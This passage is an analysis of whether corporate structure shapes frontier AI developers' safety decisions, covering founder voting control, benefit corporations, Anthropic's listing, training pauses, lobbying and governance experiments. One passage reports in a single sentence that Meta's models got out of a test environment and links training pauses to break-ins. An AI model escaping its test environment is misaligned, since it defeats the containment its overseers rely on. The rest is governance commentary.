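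Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can replace directors who oppose him. Through similar shares, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but neither is chief executive, and neither can force a decision without the other. Neither company's charter gives safety any legal priority. Directors can still spend money on safety, because courts let them judge what will benefit shareholders in the long run.

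Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. Future of Life Institute (2025) points out that Nevada lets its attorney general sue such a company for drifting from its purpose, while Delaware does not. xAI had given up the status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported, but the institute's comparison of developers still listed it as a benefit corporation in July 2025. A company can evidently drop such a public commitment without people who monitor the industry noticing for a year. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since taken over xAI, and SpaceX's listing in June 2026 concentrated power in Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

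### Changes that came before the rules

All these companies settled or changed their structures before most of the rules described earlier applied to them, and some of the changes would be very hard to reverse. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued to undo its conversion. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found he had filed too late, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts*. A later law could restore the cap on profits, but it would take money from investors who bought shares on the understanding that there was no cap, and they would fight it in court.

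Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, six weeks before the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that its market value reached about $2 trillion that day. Hardly anyone could afford to take a company of that size private, so the listing is effectively permanent. HeadTopics estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold a combined $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, so a long delay to a profitable model would cost the people who build it a great deal of money.

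Anthropic has promised its suppliers even more: about $895 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that such spending is a bet on speed and that the investors behind it will not let the companies slow down.

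That is an overstatement for a short pause. Only $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then received about $79 billion from the listing, enough to cover those commitments three times over. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the money strengthened the company's resolve to take as long as safety required. The company can afford to do that for several months. A slowdown of several years would be much harder to afford, because the company made its commitments on the assumption that revenue would keep growing quickly.

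The founders' special share will disappear once most of them have left. The board will then divide into three groups that face election in different years, so a new majority of shareholders would need more than one election to replace the board. A regulator in the 2030s may therefore face a company whose owners have changed but whose structure still reflects choices the founders made in 2026.

### The same decisions under different forms

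If corporate form determined conduct, companies with similar structures should behave alike. The table compares five developers on decisions that all of them faced.

| Company | Who can overrule the chief executive | Published weights | Training pause announced in 2026 | Relaxed or missed a commitment | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board, which the Foundation appoints, and the Foundation's safety committee | gpt-oss; leading models closed | Yes, in August and September | May relax safeguards if a rival does (2025) | Signed |
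| Anthropic | The board, most of which the Trust elects | None | Yes, for some riskier training | Dropped its pledge to pause (2026) | Signed |
| Google | Alphabet's board, and its two founders if they agree | Smaller Gemma models; leading models closed | None known | Dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons (2025) | Signed |
| Meta | In practice nobody, since Zuckerberg controls the vote | Llama, Muse Spark Open; leading models now closed | None known | Made an exception to its ban on military uses of Llama (2024) | Refused |
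| xAI | In practice nobody, since Musk controls SpaceX | Some Grok models | None known | Missed its own deadline for a safety framework (2025) | Signed the safety chapter only |

Founder control meant that few people had to agree to Meta's refusal to sign the Code. Once Zuckerberg's management had decided against signing, no group of shareholders could force it to reconsider. But founder control does not by itself explain the refusal, because Alphabet's founders could also have refused, and Google signed. Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder holds most of the votes, signed too.

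Business position explains most of the differences over open weights better than corporate form does. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to models, so publishing the best ones would give away the product. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses less by publishing its models. Zuckerberg's belief in openness matters too. But Meta began to keep its strongest models closed in 2026 while his voting control stayed the same, so corporate form can't explain that change.

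The training pauses are the best evidence that corporate form matters, because the two companies that announced them are the two with a mission-bound structure. But those companies also had the most serious known break-ins, which may explain the pauses instead. Meta disclosed that its models had also got out of a test environment, and it is not known to have paused training afterwards. That supports the view that form matters, but it is only one comparison, and Meta's incident was less serious.

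Lawyers have also debated whether corporate form explains why, in early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and OpenAI did not visibly resist them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* attributes the difference to legal design. On this reading, OpenAI's restructuring built commercial success into its governance, while Anthropic kept a stronger focus on safety but gave up some flexibility. A post on LexBlog instead attributes the difference to the leaders' convictions, because OpenAI gave way despite having the more elaborate mission structure.

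LexBlog's argument is more convincing. OpenAI's directors have a stricter legal duty on safety than Anthropic's, so if legal duties had decided the matter, OpenAI should have been the one to refuse. Still, Anthropic's form may have made it easier for its leaders to act on a conviction they already held, because its directors could turn down government business on principle with little fear that shareholders would win a lawsuit over the lost profit.

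### What a common minimum leaves to the company

The premise holds only for decisions that can still be changed when the law takes effect. When Meta published Muse Spark Open, nobody inside or outside the company could outvote Zuckerberg, and no later rule can recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it beforehand. A defender of the premise can reply that early models are weaker than later ones, so the law only needs to take effect in time for the most dangerous models. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on nobody publishing a seriously dangerous model first.

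A law can also make corporate form more important. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general enforces the framework that each company writes to comply with the law, so whoever controls the company controls much of what the state can enforce. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the company's safety policy after consulting the Trust. At Meta, the people who write the framework work for a chief executive whom the board can't remove against his will. This argument is strong for the state laws as they stand and weaker for the FRONTIER Act, under which the government would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

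Even a demanding law leaves companies free to do more than it requires. Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) compares legal limits to fences, which mark where a company may not go but don't show it "which way to walk." One board might release a model that barely passed the FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks, while another might wait for better evidence. OpenAI's safety committee has written authority to stop a release that the company's own thresholds would allow.

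Company law affects how directors use that freedom. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report published by La Nación, Gadinis gives the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk had offered far more than the Twitter directors' advisers thought the company was worth, so in Gadinis's view the directors' duty to shareholders would have required them to sell even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

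The directors could also have decided to sell anyway. Delaware law does not set how much weight each interest should get. Fried and Reiter note that directors might count profit as a third of the decision, or a fifth, and a court will accept the result if they were informed, had no personal stake and made a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue over the balance. They need at least 2% of the shares before a listing, but in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's listing therefore reduced the stake needed for a lawsuit from about $22 billion, at the offer price, to $2 million. But a shareholder is at least as likely to sue for more profit as for more safety.

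Outsiders will also find it hard to tell how directors strike the balance. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its public purpose only every other year, and the company need not publish the report, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, told HeadTopics' source that Anthropic's form could in theory help it balance safety and growth, but objected that the founders' power prevents the public from holding the company to account through shareholder activism. Meta shows why that might matter. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve child-safety concerns, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at its annual meetings, The Straits Times reports.

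### How developers influence the law

Developers also help decide the legal minimum, so the people who control them now can affect the law before it binds anyone. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves, according to documents TIME published in 2023. The final AI Act does not treat such models as high-risk by default, although many other companies and several governments also wanted this.

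The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 is more revealing because the companies took different sides. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and State Senator Scott Wiener accepted several. One change removed the attorney general's power to sue a developer over careless safety practices before they caused a catastrophe, though he could still ask a court to stop dangerous conduct. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder law that replaced it.

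Corporate form does not predict these positions well. OpenAI, then controlled by a nonprofit, took the same side as Meta, and the founder who controls xAI sided with the safety campaigners. Anthropic, a company with a public mission, is harder to judge. Its support helped two safety bills, but the company also helped to narrow a law that would have bound it, by persuading Wiener to give up a power that would have let the state act before a disaster. Anthropic argued that punishing results would work better than prescribing methods that nobody yet understood well.

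Developers and their executives now also fund election campaigns. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state rules. Meta set up its own groups to support candidates in state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Brockman used his own money, so OpenAI's Foundation had no vote on it. A charter that limits what directors do with a company's models does not govern how executives spend the money they personally make from those models.

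Principle and self-interest are difficult to separate here. In 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow AI development. *AI Governance*, a commentary by the investment firm Variant, observes that a coordinated slowdown would also have held Anthropic's competitors in place while it was ahead. Variant invests in technology companies and may have its own reasons to be sceptical, but the observation applies to any leading company that asks for regulation. Support for a law is therefore weak evidence about a company's mission unless the law would make the company give up something its rivals would not.

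### The case that form matters little even without a law

All these objections assume that corporate form makes a difference before the law constrains developers. The record of the mission-bound companies gives reason to doubt this. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival did. The Foundation and the Trust both existed, in some form, when the companies made these changes, and neither is known to have objected publicly.

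OpenAI's directors used their full power in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman, apparently in part because they thought he was not careful enough about safety. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board agreed to take him back. All but one of the directors gave up their seats. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, describes this as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted a long way from its original commitments. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its employees and Microsoft, its main supplier of money and computing power.

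Guardians can also do harm by acting too boldly. Fried and Reiter draw a comparison with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it let a self-appointed board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales in Israel by letting a local licence run out. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell the ice cream permanently. The board had hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what it wanted. The outcome was similar at OpenAI, where Altman stayed, while Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, reportedly among the leaders most concerned about safety, eventually left and started rival companies.

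Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, so their evidence is thin. They admit that OpenAI's directors may simply have disliked Altman. The structures have also changed since 2023. OpenAI's safety committee can now stop a single release without dismissing anyone, a much smaller step that is less likely to provoke a staff revolt.

A Lawfare article takes a middle position. It argues that little stops ordinary benefit corporations from putting profit first, because they can use their public purpose as a pretext, but that the extra arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic are more promising. In *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026), written for Fortune before Anthropic's listing, Gadinis also asks for more, arguing that the company's mission "needs machinery."

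Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, that careless rivals would set the pace, suggests that law and corporate form may work better together than either does alone. If a law held every developer to decent safeguards, careful companies would lose less ground to careless ones. Directors who wanted to wait another three months could then do so more easily, and it would matter more whether a trust or a founder had chosen them. Nobody has been able to test this yet, but if it is right, binding regulation would make corporate form matter more, contrary to the premise, at least at companies whose directors want to be careful.

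It should be possible to find out whether these governance structures affect decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer name the person who can stop a decision and publish how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. They would count a power to stop as real only if someone had used it or tested it while independent observers watched. OpenAI's safety committee has had the power to halt a release since at least October 2025, but in its main accounts of its August pause, the company does not say whether the committee had any part in ordering it. Anthropic could publish how often its Trust has asked for a change and what happened next. Neither company needs a new law to release this information, which would reveal far more about how their structures work than their charters do.
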